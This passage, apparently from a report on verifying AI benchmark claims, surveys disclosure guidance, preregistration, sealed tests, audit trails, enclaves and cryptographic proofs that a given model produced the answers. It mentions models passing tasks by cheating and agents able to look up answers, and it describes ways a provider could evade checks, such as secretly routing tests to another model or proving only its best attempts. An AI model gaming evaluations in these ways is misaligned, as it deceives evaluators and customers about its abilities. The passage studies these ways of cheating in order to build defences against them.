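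The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further. A single run cannot show whether a model that passes 70% of attempts always fails the same 30% of tasks or fails different tasks each time. They therefore ran each task five times and asked for reports to include the variation between runs. As an example of what transcripts can reveal, they cited a simulated customer service test in which the most common violation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, did not show up in the final scores.

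A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), covers public documentation of models and datasets. It requires companies to identify a model well enough for readers to tell whether a given model is the one described, but evaluation results are optional. Companies don't have to use the template, but they can't truthfully claim to follow it if they leave out required information. NIST plans to submit the final text to international standards bodies, and any resulting standard would also be voluntary.

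This requirement would help with a case like Llama 4 Maverick, where two different models had similar names. It would help less with Claude Fable 5, because the draft defines a model as its architecture and weights and excludes filters that run alongside it. A company could meet the requirement without disclosing that a second model answers some questions. NIST left whole systems for later because it considered documentation practices for them less mature, and asked reviewers whether to widen the definition.

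Canada's industry department, ISED, published broader advice for evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of an international series. The document asks them to state the purpose and method of a test, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. To show why uncertainty matters, it describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 would not show that another model is better.

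The advice on conflicts of interest applies to operators as well as labs. Arena's policy does not require entries to show whether the provider is also a paying customer. Arena could easily add this, though outsiders could not verify it without access to Arena's accounts.

ISED also recommends keeping some things private, including dangerous material and a large share of the test questions. Evaluators can then describe how they built the test and give the details to trusted bodies such as government institutes. Readers would have to rely on those bodies, which is better than relying only on the company with an interest in the score.

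*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes closest of any of this guidance to asking how many attempts preceded a result. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. *Best Practice* says that evaluators who adjust a test as they go should document every version, with what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This record would include the settings that did worse as well as the one that did best. However, the advice is for independent evaluators and does not oblige a lab to publish such a record when it launches a model.

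The same document notes that the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects what the test was meant to measure and not a flaw in how it was run), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which legally requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. The chapter covers assessments of serious risks, which companies report mainly to the EU's AI Office. It does not govern what labs disclose with a score in a launch post, where they still follow custom.

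### A specimen disclosure

The following disclosure for a single score brings these requests together. Models M and N and all the figures are invented.

| Fact | Specimen entry | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Model M passed 62.4% of 500 bug-fixing tasks, averaged over five runs that ranged from 61.4% to 63.4% | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for similar tasks: 58.4% to 66.4% | Yes, from the results for each task |
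| Limits | The test does not cover projects that take longer than a day | Yes, by reading the tasks |
| System | Version of 3 November 2026, high effort, no system prompt, same service as in the public API | Partly, by comparing answers |
| Fallback | Model N answered 10 of the 500 tasks after a filter blocked Model M | Only if the API reports each fallback |
| Test conditions | Benchmark version 2.1, public harness, two-hour limit, no internet access, one attempt per task in each run | Partly, from transcripts |
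| Recalled answers | The lab flagged 40 tasks, and Model M passed 61.1% of the other 460 | The score, but not the choice of tasks |
| Cheating | 15 of 2,500 attempts passed by cheating and count as failures (the score would be 63.0% if they counted as passes) | Yes, from transcripts |
| Other attempts | Three other variants scored 58.0%, 60.2% and 61.6%, and the lab ran the chosen one again after selecting it | No |
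| Interests | The lab ran the test itself and helped to pay for the benchmark | Partly, if the benchmark's funding is public |
| Material withheld | Transcripts of 12 tasks that reveal security flaws | The gap is visible, but not what it contains |

Several of these checks work only if the lab publishes its results for each task and most of the transcripts. Even then, outsiders have to trust that the transcripts are genuine and that the lab has not left out any runs. Arena could confirm the number of variants tested privately on its own leaderboard, because it knows how many each provider entered.

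## Registering, sealing and recording a benchmark run

In the specimen disclosure, outsiders had no way at all to check how many other variants the lab had tested. Several groups have proposed procedures that would create evidence of such facts during the test, so that readers need not rely on what the lab writes afterwards. The proposals draw on five steps:

| Step | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
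| Registration: the lab lists its entries and settings before the test | Hidden attempts |
| Commitment: the lab publishes a code that fixes the submitted files | Changes made after the lab has seen questions or results |
| Sealing: the organisers keep the questions secret until the test | Preparation for those particular questions |
| Central run: one operator tests every entry with the same harness | Differences in settings |
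| Records: the operator publishes the answers, logs and scoring code | Scoring errors that nobody else could find |

### Registering attempts in advance

A lab or evaluator registers a test by recording beforehand which models it will test, with which settings, and how it will report the results. Scientists preregister experiments in the same way. If a lab registers three variants and publishes one score, readers can see that two scores are missing. If Meta had registered its 27 private variants on Arena, readers could have allowed for the luck involved in picking the best.

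*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, gives full credit only if a report states whether the lab registered how it would interpret possible results, publicly or with a credible third party. The aim is to stop a lab from moving the danger threshold once it knows the score. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU's AI Office, set out a general protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*.

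Few evaluators do it yet. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations, has a field for preregistration. According to Manifund's *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks that the format's creators examined. (The page promotes PRML, another format for registering evaluation claims, so its writer has an interest in pointing out the gap.)

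*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studies p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting one that gives the desired result, and registered its tests before the models they would use were released. The study first ran 14 models on two tasks with 11 configurations each, which gave 308 combinations to choose from. The full protocol was registered on 25 March 2026 and included a rule for which future models would count. The rule admitted mid-tier chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI that were released after that date and listed on OpenRouter. Six models qualified. Grok 4.20, the earliest, served as the formal test, and the other five showed whether the result persisted.

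The researchers could not have tried those six models before registering, because the models were not yet public. Without such an obstacle, a lab can run a public benchmark as often as it likes and register only when it knows the result. Since a lab always has early access to its own models, registration reveals its attempts only if the lab cannot get the questions.

A lab also can't settle every detail before it trains a model. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* therefore proposes registering in two stages. Researchers describe the problem, the data and the measure of success before training, then add the method and training details before they open the test data. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) allows later changes to the plan but requires a log of them. The study logged 147 amendments to its own plan. Allowing logged changes is more realistic than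 requiring a fixed plan, but it leaves readers to judge whether the study kept its original commitments.

### Fixing the files with a hash

A commitment usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A lab can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing them. If it later hands over the file, the recipient can recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed.

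A plain hash does not hide the contents of a short file. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has 4^10, or about a million, possible versions, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The publisher can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and revealing the number later.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a study of automatic fact-checking, hashed the four files of model predictions behind its results and dated the list of hashes with OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors such records in the Bitcoin blockchain. Anyone can use the hashes to confirm that the released files are the ones on the list. The blockchain entry was still pending when the paper was written, so the date depended on the service's own servers.

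A timestamp shows only that the files existed by a certain date. The researchers conclude that the predictions were fixed before the analysis, but someone could analyse the predictions first and hash them afterwards. The hash also does not show which model made the predictions.

### Sealing the questions

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) presents the most complete plan for a sealed test, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers would invite people to submit difficult tasks, and contributors could not enter a model in the same round. A small committee would select the tasks, encrypt them and publish a hash of the encrypted archive. Labs would have to freeze their submissions before seeing any of the tasks.

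Labs would know the rules in advance, including the input format, the time limits and the scoring policy, but not the kinds of task. Within two to four weeks of the results, the organisers would release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

Cruz and Aji cite evidence that familiar questions inflate scores. When researchers tested models on new school mathematics problems written to match the benchmark GSM8K, accuracy fell by up to 13% for some models. Freezing the submissions before revealing the tasks would prevent a lab from tuning its model to the tasks. The published hash would let outsiders check that the organisers had not changed the tasks after seeing the answers, but it would not prove that the tasks had stayed secret, because the hash would be the same even if a committee member had passed them to a lab.

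*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PeerBench and a working prototype of it. The platform tests models continuously and divides the work among many people. A contributor writes a private test with a scoring program, and the platform records a commitment to both. Each registered model takes the test once. At least three reviewers, who see only small random parts of the test, rate its quality from −1 to 2. The platform later retires the test and publishes it with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews.

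Better tests count for more in a model's overall score. The weight of a test is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

where q is the average rating, with more weight for reviewers of good standing, and ρ is the contributor's reputation. A test rated 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 has a weight of 1.35, and the highest possible weight is 2. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6 even for a test rated 0, so a good record can make up for a poor test. Reputation is mainly the sum of a contributor's past ratings, so people can also build it up with many average tests.

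Reviewers gain standing by agreeing with the consensus. This discourages careless or dishonest ratings, but it also penalises a reviewer who is the only one to notice a real fault. In the full design, contributors and reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave.

Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between speed and fairness. The fairest test would use questions written before a model's release, put them to all models at the same time and never use them again. But labs would then have to wait for the next round, and contributors would have to keep writing new questions. The prototype therefore prioritizes testing models as soon as they arrive, so a lab whose earlier model has taken a test may have trained its next model on the questions.

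PeerBench, like most leaderboards, sends its questions to the provider's servers. Providers often promise not to store prompts, but an evaluator has to trust them to keep that promise. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. By this rule, questions sent to a proprietary model can be used for only one round.

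### Private questions with a public design

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a Stanford-led proposal by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content comprises the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

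Part of their argument comes from economics. A developer that knows exactly how much each skill counts can put all its effort into the skills that raise the score most easily. Hiding the weights encourages it to spread its effort. In the model they cite, hiding the weights can work better than any open scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the tester which skills it can easily improve.

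Truong and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they examined fully met their ideal, and the closest examples come from outside language models. The College Board keeps current questions for the SAT, an American university admission test, secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST tests face recognition systems on images it never shows to the companies, and publishes its protocols and detailed results. Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL language model leaderboards private, but it discloses less about their design and sells training data to AI developers, which creates a conflict of interest.

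They disagree with Cruz and Aji about what should happen after the test. Permanent secrecy lets an operator reuse questions and compare models from different years, which is cheaper than writing a new test every time. But if the scoring rules also stay private, outsiders can't recheck a score.

Outside checks have found serious faults in benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on GSM8K, but after researchers corrected its faulty questions, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults that an earlier review by engineers had missed. A benchmark that only its operator can read probably has faults too, so temporary secrecy is better than permanent secrecy where organisers can afford new questions.

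### Running every entry in one place

Labs that run a sealed test themselves can still choose favourable settings. Under Cruz and Aji's plan, the organisers would run every entry through one harness with the same limits on time, answer length and tool use. They would also decide in advance how to treat crashes, retries and randomness.

Competitions already work this way. Sculley and colleagues wrote their paper at Kaggle, a competition platform that belongs to Google, so they were recommending their own business, and their parent company competes on AI leaderboards. But their case rests on a long record. In Kaggle's code competitions, entrants submit programs that run on isolated servers without network access, so the test data never reaches them. Some competitions go further and use answers or questions that do not exist when entrants submit:

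- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that biologists had not yet worked out in the laboratory. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published findings.
- For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems.
- The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software bug reports collected in the meantime.

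Even careful organisers leak information. In a competition to detect signals from extraterrestrials, the files' timestamps revealed the answers. In another, on predicting earthquakes, a research paper had already described the test data. Sculley and colleagues argue that thousands of competing teams find such leaks quickly, and that the organisers can then correct them for everyone.

These competitions depend on entrants handing over their models or code, but the leading labs' weights are among their most valuable trade secrets. Wohnig and colleagues suggest submitting the model in a container, a package with everything needed to run it. An ordinary container makes the test easier to standardise, but it does not hide the weights from whoever controls the machine.

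Cruz and Aji would let labs take part through an API instead of handing over their weights. The lab would name a version and promise not to change it during the test. The harness could send a few questions twice to catch changes, but Cruz and Aji admit that these measures "cannot detect hidden routing". They would therefore rank API entries separately, as weaker evidence. Most of the top-ranked models would be API entries.

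A central run also makes everyone depend on one operator. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found four unnoticed errors in maintained public leaderboards that were large enough to change the rankings. All four arose in the harness, the software that ran the tests, not in the benchmarks. Cruz and Aji propose disclosing any harness error and rerunning every entry. To limit the power of any one group, they would have different people set the rules, choose the tasks, run the tests and write the report.

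Their suggested pilot has 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each, and would take 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing. With so few tasks, the ranking would depend heavily on which ones the committee picked. Wohnig and colleagues suggest funding their own system with modest entry fees and public money, and having a neutral body such as NIST run it.

### Keeping records that others can recheck

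If the operator publishes each answer and the scoring code, anyone can recalculate the scores. Explaining how the system reached its answers also requires records of the run.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026), a study of AI agents that review medical literature, shows how an evaluator can collect such records. The researchers ran each system behind a proxy, a program that relayed and logged every call to a model. A second program blocked all network access except to their own document collection. They published the logs for each task, the costs and a hash of each system's code. Because the researchers recorded the logs themselves, the logs are good evidence of what the agents looked up, but they cannot show which weights a remote provider used to answer a call.

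Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra, whose article *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, wants the following information to accompany every score:

- the results of manual reviews of the benchmark, including what the reviewers removed
- requirements that the tests assume but the task descriptions leave out
- the steps taken against leaks
- the remaining uncertainty
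- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

The same rule would apply to labs' internal benchmarks. With this trail, readers would have had warning of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. But the trail mainly documents the benchmark, and a lab could supply everything on the list without saying how many variants it had tried, so it would need to be combined with registration.

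*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much existing records can prove. It examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which should be easier to audit than most because it uses a shared harness and publishes its logs. For nine HAL configurations, each a benchmark with one or more agents, the audit checked whether answers could have reached the model by each of three routes. It counted a route as closed only if there was complete evidence that it was blocked.

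| Route | Open | Partly open | Closed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Looking up answers during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks through the harness | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

An open route shows only that a leak was possible. Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in four configurations, three in current versions and one in an older version, all through the harness. They did not confirm that any agent in these configurations had looked up answers, although this would often have been easy. Of the 40 web searches they ran for 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, seven led directly to the solution and another 23 led to it in part.

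They also tested whether two models knew more about SWE-bench Verified than about similar bug fixes from the same projects. Given three guesses, GPT-4.1 named a file that needed changing in 71% of the benchmark's tasks and 61% of the others. With 100 pairs of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 percentage points, so the result was inconclusive.

Some questions stayed open partly because run logs were missing. Yang and colleagues recorded missing evidence as "unknown" instead of assuming that nothing had gone wrong. This is the right rule, because otherwise the operators with the fewest records would look the cleanest. The records also needed interpretation. Before discussing their differences, the two people who coded the evidence agreed on 77% of individual judgements, but they agreed on the confirmed leaks for only four of the nine configurations.

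Records can also mislead. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* describes a grading program that wrote entries into the agent's log, so anyone studying the log was partly studying the grader. It concludes that logs must identify who wrote each entry. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose recording auditors' decisions on a blockchain and list tamper-proof leaderboards among the uses. This would make records hard to alter later, but it would not correct entries that were false from the start.

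### Which proposals exist in practice

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Registration | Researchers have used it in individual studies, but rarely for benchmarks |
| LLM Olympiad | Only on paper: Cruz and Aji report no event and call for a pilot |
| PeerBench | A prototype is online, but it reaches models through their providers' servers |
| Competitions | Kaggle has run them for over a decade, with models or code that entrants hand over |
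| Private questions, public design | The SAT and NIST's face recognition tests come close |
| Audit trail | Ganhotra's full list is a proposal, though HAL and some others publish run logs |

None of these projects combines all five steps for proprietary models.

### One submission from start to finish

This invented example shows how the steps would work together. A lab has three variants of a programming model, A, B and C, and is willing to hand over their files. An operator has written 1,000 new tasks.

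| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator publishes a hash of the encrypted tasks | The tasks did not change afterwards | Whether anyone leaked them |
| The lab registers A, B and C, with their settings | The lab entered three variants | How many others it tried on different tests |
| The lab publishes a hash of each variant's files | The files did not change afterwards | Whether these files will give the answers |
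| The operator receives the files, checks the hashes and runs each variant once, offline | These files gave the answers, if the operator is honest | Whether customers will get the same model |
| The operator publishes all three scores, the tasks, the logs and the scoring code | The scores follow from the published answers | Whether the logs are complete and genuine |

Variant A solves 612 tasks, B solves 630 and C solves 641. The lab launches C and advertises its score of 64.1%. Registration lets readers see the three variants' average, 62.8%, as well as the advertised score. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the best of three equally good variants could be expected to beat their average by up to 1.3 points through luck alone, and C beat it by 1.3 points. The results are therefore weak evidence that C is better than the other two.

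Registration cannot reveal whether the lab tried 27 variants on older tests before registering these three. New tasks remove the effect of luck in any such earlier selection, as new votes do on Arena, but the lab may still benefit from practice on similar tasks. Cruz and Aji's plan to keep even the types of task secret would make such practice less useful.

Now suppose the lab keeps its files and lets the operator test the variants through an API. It still registers the variants and publishes their hashes. When the operator sends the tasks for variant C, the lab secretly answers with a larger model, D, which solves 700 of them. An auditor later asks for C's files and calculates their hash, which matches the published one. The check succeeds even though C answered none of the tasks, because it only compares the files with the published hash.

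The auditor could detect the deception only by running C on the published tasks and finding that it solves about 64% of them instead of 70%. That requires the weights, and a lab that withheld them from the operator would probably withhold them from an auditor too. Without the weights, outsiders could not even check the hash, because they would have no file to compute it from.

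## Proving with hardware or cryptography which model ran

In the invented submission above, a lab published the hash of variant C, secretly answered the test with a larger model D, and still passed the hash check. To rule this out, outsiders need evidence that the committed weights produced the answers. For a single question, the lab has to show that

y = F(W, x, r) and H(W) = c

Here x is the full prompt, including any system prompt, y is the answer, W is the weights, and c is the hash the lab published. H is the hash function, and F is the program that runs the model with its settings. The random seed, r, is a number that determines which word the model picks when several are likely. Anyone who has the weights can check both equations by running the model. A lab that keeps its weights secret can have secure hardware certify the run, or it can supply a mathematical proof.

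### Running the test in a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a closed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one for a case in which the lab won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal its questions:

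1. The enclave starts from a public software image. The chip hashes the firmware and the image, and these hashes are called the measurement.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key, using a signing key that never leaves the hardware. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. The lab and the auditor check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key. They also compare the measurement with that of the image they expect, which anyone can rebuild from the published code.
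4. The lab encrypts its weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the scoring code, so that only the enclave can open them.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes these files, runs the test and outputs a single score.
6. The chip signs a second attestation, which ties the hashes of the weights, code and questions to the score. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

A reader can then compare the logged hash of the weights with the one the lab published. If the lab had loaded D instead of C, the hashes would differ. The attestation also identifies the scoring code, but doesn't show that the code was correct. Since only the total score leaves the enclave, outsiders could not find faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified unless the auditor later released the questions.

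Schnabl and colleagues tried this by running a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Setup | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
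| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 4 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 4 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 16 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining gap between the enclave and a GPU comes from running the model on an ordinary processor. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU ($2.61 to $0.12) is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. A test of 500 tasks with 1,000 tokens of output each would take about 75 hours in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes on the GPU.

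The attested score is for the 4-bit version of the model, which did worse than the 16-bit version. An enclave can certify that it made the 4-bit version from the original weights, but readers would still have to accept the 4-bit version's score as a stand-in for the original's.

Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, also support enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version built on them to have an overhead of perhaps 5 times, but in 2025 such an enclave could not span several GPUs, which excluded the largest models. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey posted on GitHub, calls GPU enclaves the practical route and lists one product, Tinfoil Modelwrap, that ties a commitment to the weights to the enclave's measurement. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, describes a related June 2025 design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs for Anthropic's own servers,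 in which a server receives decryption keys only after a chip has measured every stage of its startup. Anthropic described the design as an early sketch.

### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof lets readers check which model ran without trusting a chip. The lab publishes a file showing that the two equations hold, and anyone can check it without having the weights or repeating the run. The checker learns the prompt, the answer and the hash, but nothing more about the weights.

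Some calculations can be checked without redoing them. One example is multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), which makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose the lab claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random list of numbers v and compares A × (B × v) with C × v, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results will almost never match. When the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near 2 billion, a wrong C passes at most about once in 2 billion tries.

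Proof systems apply related checks to every step of the model's computation. The lab first commits to all the intermediate numbers. The random choices used in the checks come from a hash of that commitment, so the lab can't adjust its numbers to suit the checks. The proof includes the few values the checker needs and evidence that they match the commitment.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to benchmark scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the two sides. The lab proves that the model produced each answer and attaches the same hash of the weights to every proof. It can publish all the proofs so that readers can calculate the score themselves, or add a further proof that reveals only the accuracy. The weights stay secret, though the model's general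 design is still revealed.

South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to produce one proof for nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, and each new token required another proof. The next year, *DiFR* (2025) still described such proofs as impractical, citing 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through a system called zkLLM. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that even a small model, GPT-2, is still slow to prove without a GPU.

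The two fastest results date from late 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai that proves a whole sequence at once. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic researchers and academic partners present FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

| System and model | Parameters | What one proof covers | Proving time | Reported by |
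|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, nanoGPT | 250,000 | One new token | 2,781 s | South and colleagues |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 s | *DiFR* |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Small | About 124 million | 16 tokens of context | 104 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | A window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | Solberg |

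The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable. The FlashProve figure is an average based on 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 windows. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. In Solberg's own comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

Sable takes about 23 milliseconds to prove each token, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A benchmark of 500 questions of that length would occupy one GPU for about 13 hours and cost $32, which a lab launching a model can afford. The proofs would fill about 66 gigabytes, and checking them would take one processor core under three hours.

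Because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, each one reveals a little about the calculation, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for open-weight models. Outsiders can already run those models, but the proofs could still help someone who has the published hash and lacks the hardware to run a 32-billion-parameter model.

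FlashProve hides the weights, so it suits the leading labs better. Solberg, who works on the competing system, gives a detailed account of FlashProve's limits. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the window. That is enough for a multiple-choice question that the model answers with one letter, but not for a long solution. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the most likely one. The researchers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but they tested the programs that carry it out rather than proving them correct.

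FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices, so a provider could raise its score by generating several answers and proving only the best. Suppose a model solves 60% of programming tasks on the first try, and the provider can tell which solutions work. With three hidden attempts per task, the score would rise to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and the committed model would still have written every answer. Sable prevents this by deriving the random seed from a number the client supplies.

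### The model that can be proved

Both systems prove that a modified version of the model ran. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. Proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to convert the model and serve the converted version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token is the same in both versions at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg found that the conversion lowered scores by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points on MMLU and on the school mathematics test GSM8K. That is more than the 1.3 points between the top two models on DeepSWE in September 2026, so a lab would probably object to being ranked by its converted version unless its rivals were too.

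In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving that each rounding step stayed within permitted limits. This would let providers keep their usual software and random sampling. The measured proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that it is zero-knowledge is still incomplete.

Checking only part of the calculation is much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate number and then reveals those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Each partial proof leaves most of the calculation unchecked and reveals the weights along the path.

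### Cheaper checks

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. If a model answers "blue" with probability 0.80, an auditor can get that number from a single response that includes its log-probability, but would need about 250 responses to estimate it to within 5 percentage points from text alone. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that seven of eleven API services returned log-probabilities in March 2025. OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none.

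Kim and Lee propose one log-probability per token as a minimum standard of transparency because it is easy to provide and allows outside screening. But an auditor still needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. A provider that recognises the test can also evade this check, as it can a text-based one, by sending the test to the advertised model and returning that model's log-probabilities.

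Someone who holds the weights can check a lab's answers by re-running a small random sample. To raise an accuracy score by 5 points, a lab must replace at least 5% of the answers. Re-running 59 randomly chosen answers then gives the checker a 95% chance of picking at least one replacement (1 − 0.95^59). The lab must hand over all its answers before it learns which ones will be checked.

The checker must then detect a substituted model despite small rounding differences between machines. In *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a compressed record of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished text through the trusted weights and compares the values, which is much faster than generating the text again. In the experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Cankaya (2026) of the Machine Intelligence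 Research Institute showed that the checker can require an exact match if both sides fix the right conditions. Cankaya also predicted the exact results of four kinds of Nvidia chip by simulating their rounding in software.

For a secret model, the trusted copy has to stay somewhere the lab accepts, such as a government institute or the lab itself. An independent inspector inside the lab could hash the weights, start the test, and read the routing rules and logs. The inspector could also ask how many variants the lab had tried, which neither an enclave nor a proof reveals. But readers would have to trust the inspector to be skilled and independent, and the lab to show everything relevant. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to this arrangement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

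| Method | What it shows | Whom readers must trust | Cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | The answers fit a known model | The provider, not to reroute the test | Almost nothing | Available from some APIs |
| Re-running a sample | The trusted copy gives the same answers | Whoever holds the copy | A few dozen answers | Usable now with open weights, otherwise needs the lab's consent |
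| Inspector in the lab | What the inspector saw, possibly including other runs | The inspector, and the lab's openness | Staff time and access | Possible now, but not routine |
| Enclave | These weights, code and questions gave this score | The hardware vendor | 2.2 times the price without an enclave, on the same number of processor cores | Tested on an 8-billion-parameter model; GPU enclaves are on sale |
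| Partial proof | Part of the calculation matches the commitment | The mathematics and the software | Milliseconds | Research |
| Full proof | The committed weights gave this answer | The mathematics and the software | 41 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Public research code |

FlashProve is at the top of the range for full proofs, with an overhead that Pogorelec (2026) reports as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

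A benchmark operator that wants stronger evidence soon would do best to use a GPU enclave, or a trusted copy with sampled re-runs. Full proofs are the only method here that lets any reader check a secret model without trusting a company, but nobody has used them for a public ranking yet.

### Services with several models or web access

Even a perfect proof that one model ran doesn't cover a service like Claude Fable 5, where filters decide whether another model answers. The lab would have to commit to every model, the filters and the routing rule, and then prove each step. This is easier with an enclave than with a cryptographic proof, because an enclave can measure any program that fits inside it. But a service with several large models would need several enclaves that check one another's attestations.

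Web access is harder to verify because an enclave can record what arrived from a website, but not how the site produced it. A tool that appears to look up a page could send the question to a server where the lab runs a stronger model. The attestation would correctly identify the weights inside the enclave, even though the answer came from outside. The operator could prevent this by cutting off internet access and supplying a fixed collection of pages, but that would test something narrower than open web search.

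### A different model for customers

A lab could honestly attest which model it tested and then sell customers a different one. Schnabl and colleagues therefore extend their method to the model customers use. The enclave that serves customers loads weights only if their hash matches that of the audited weights, and it attaches a signed statement to each reply. Customers can then verify that the reply came from the model that earned the score.

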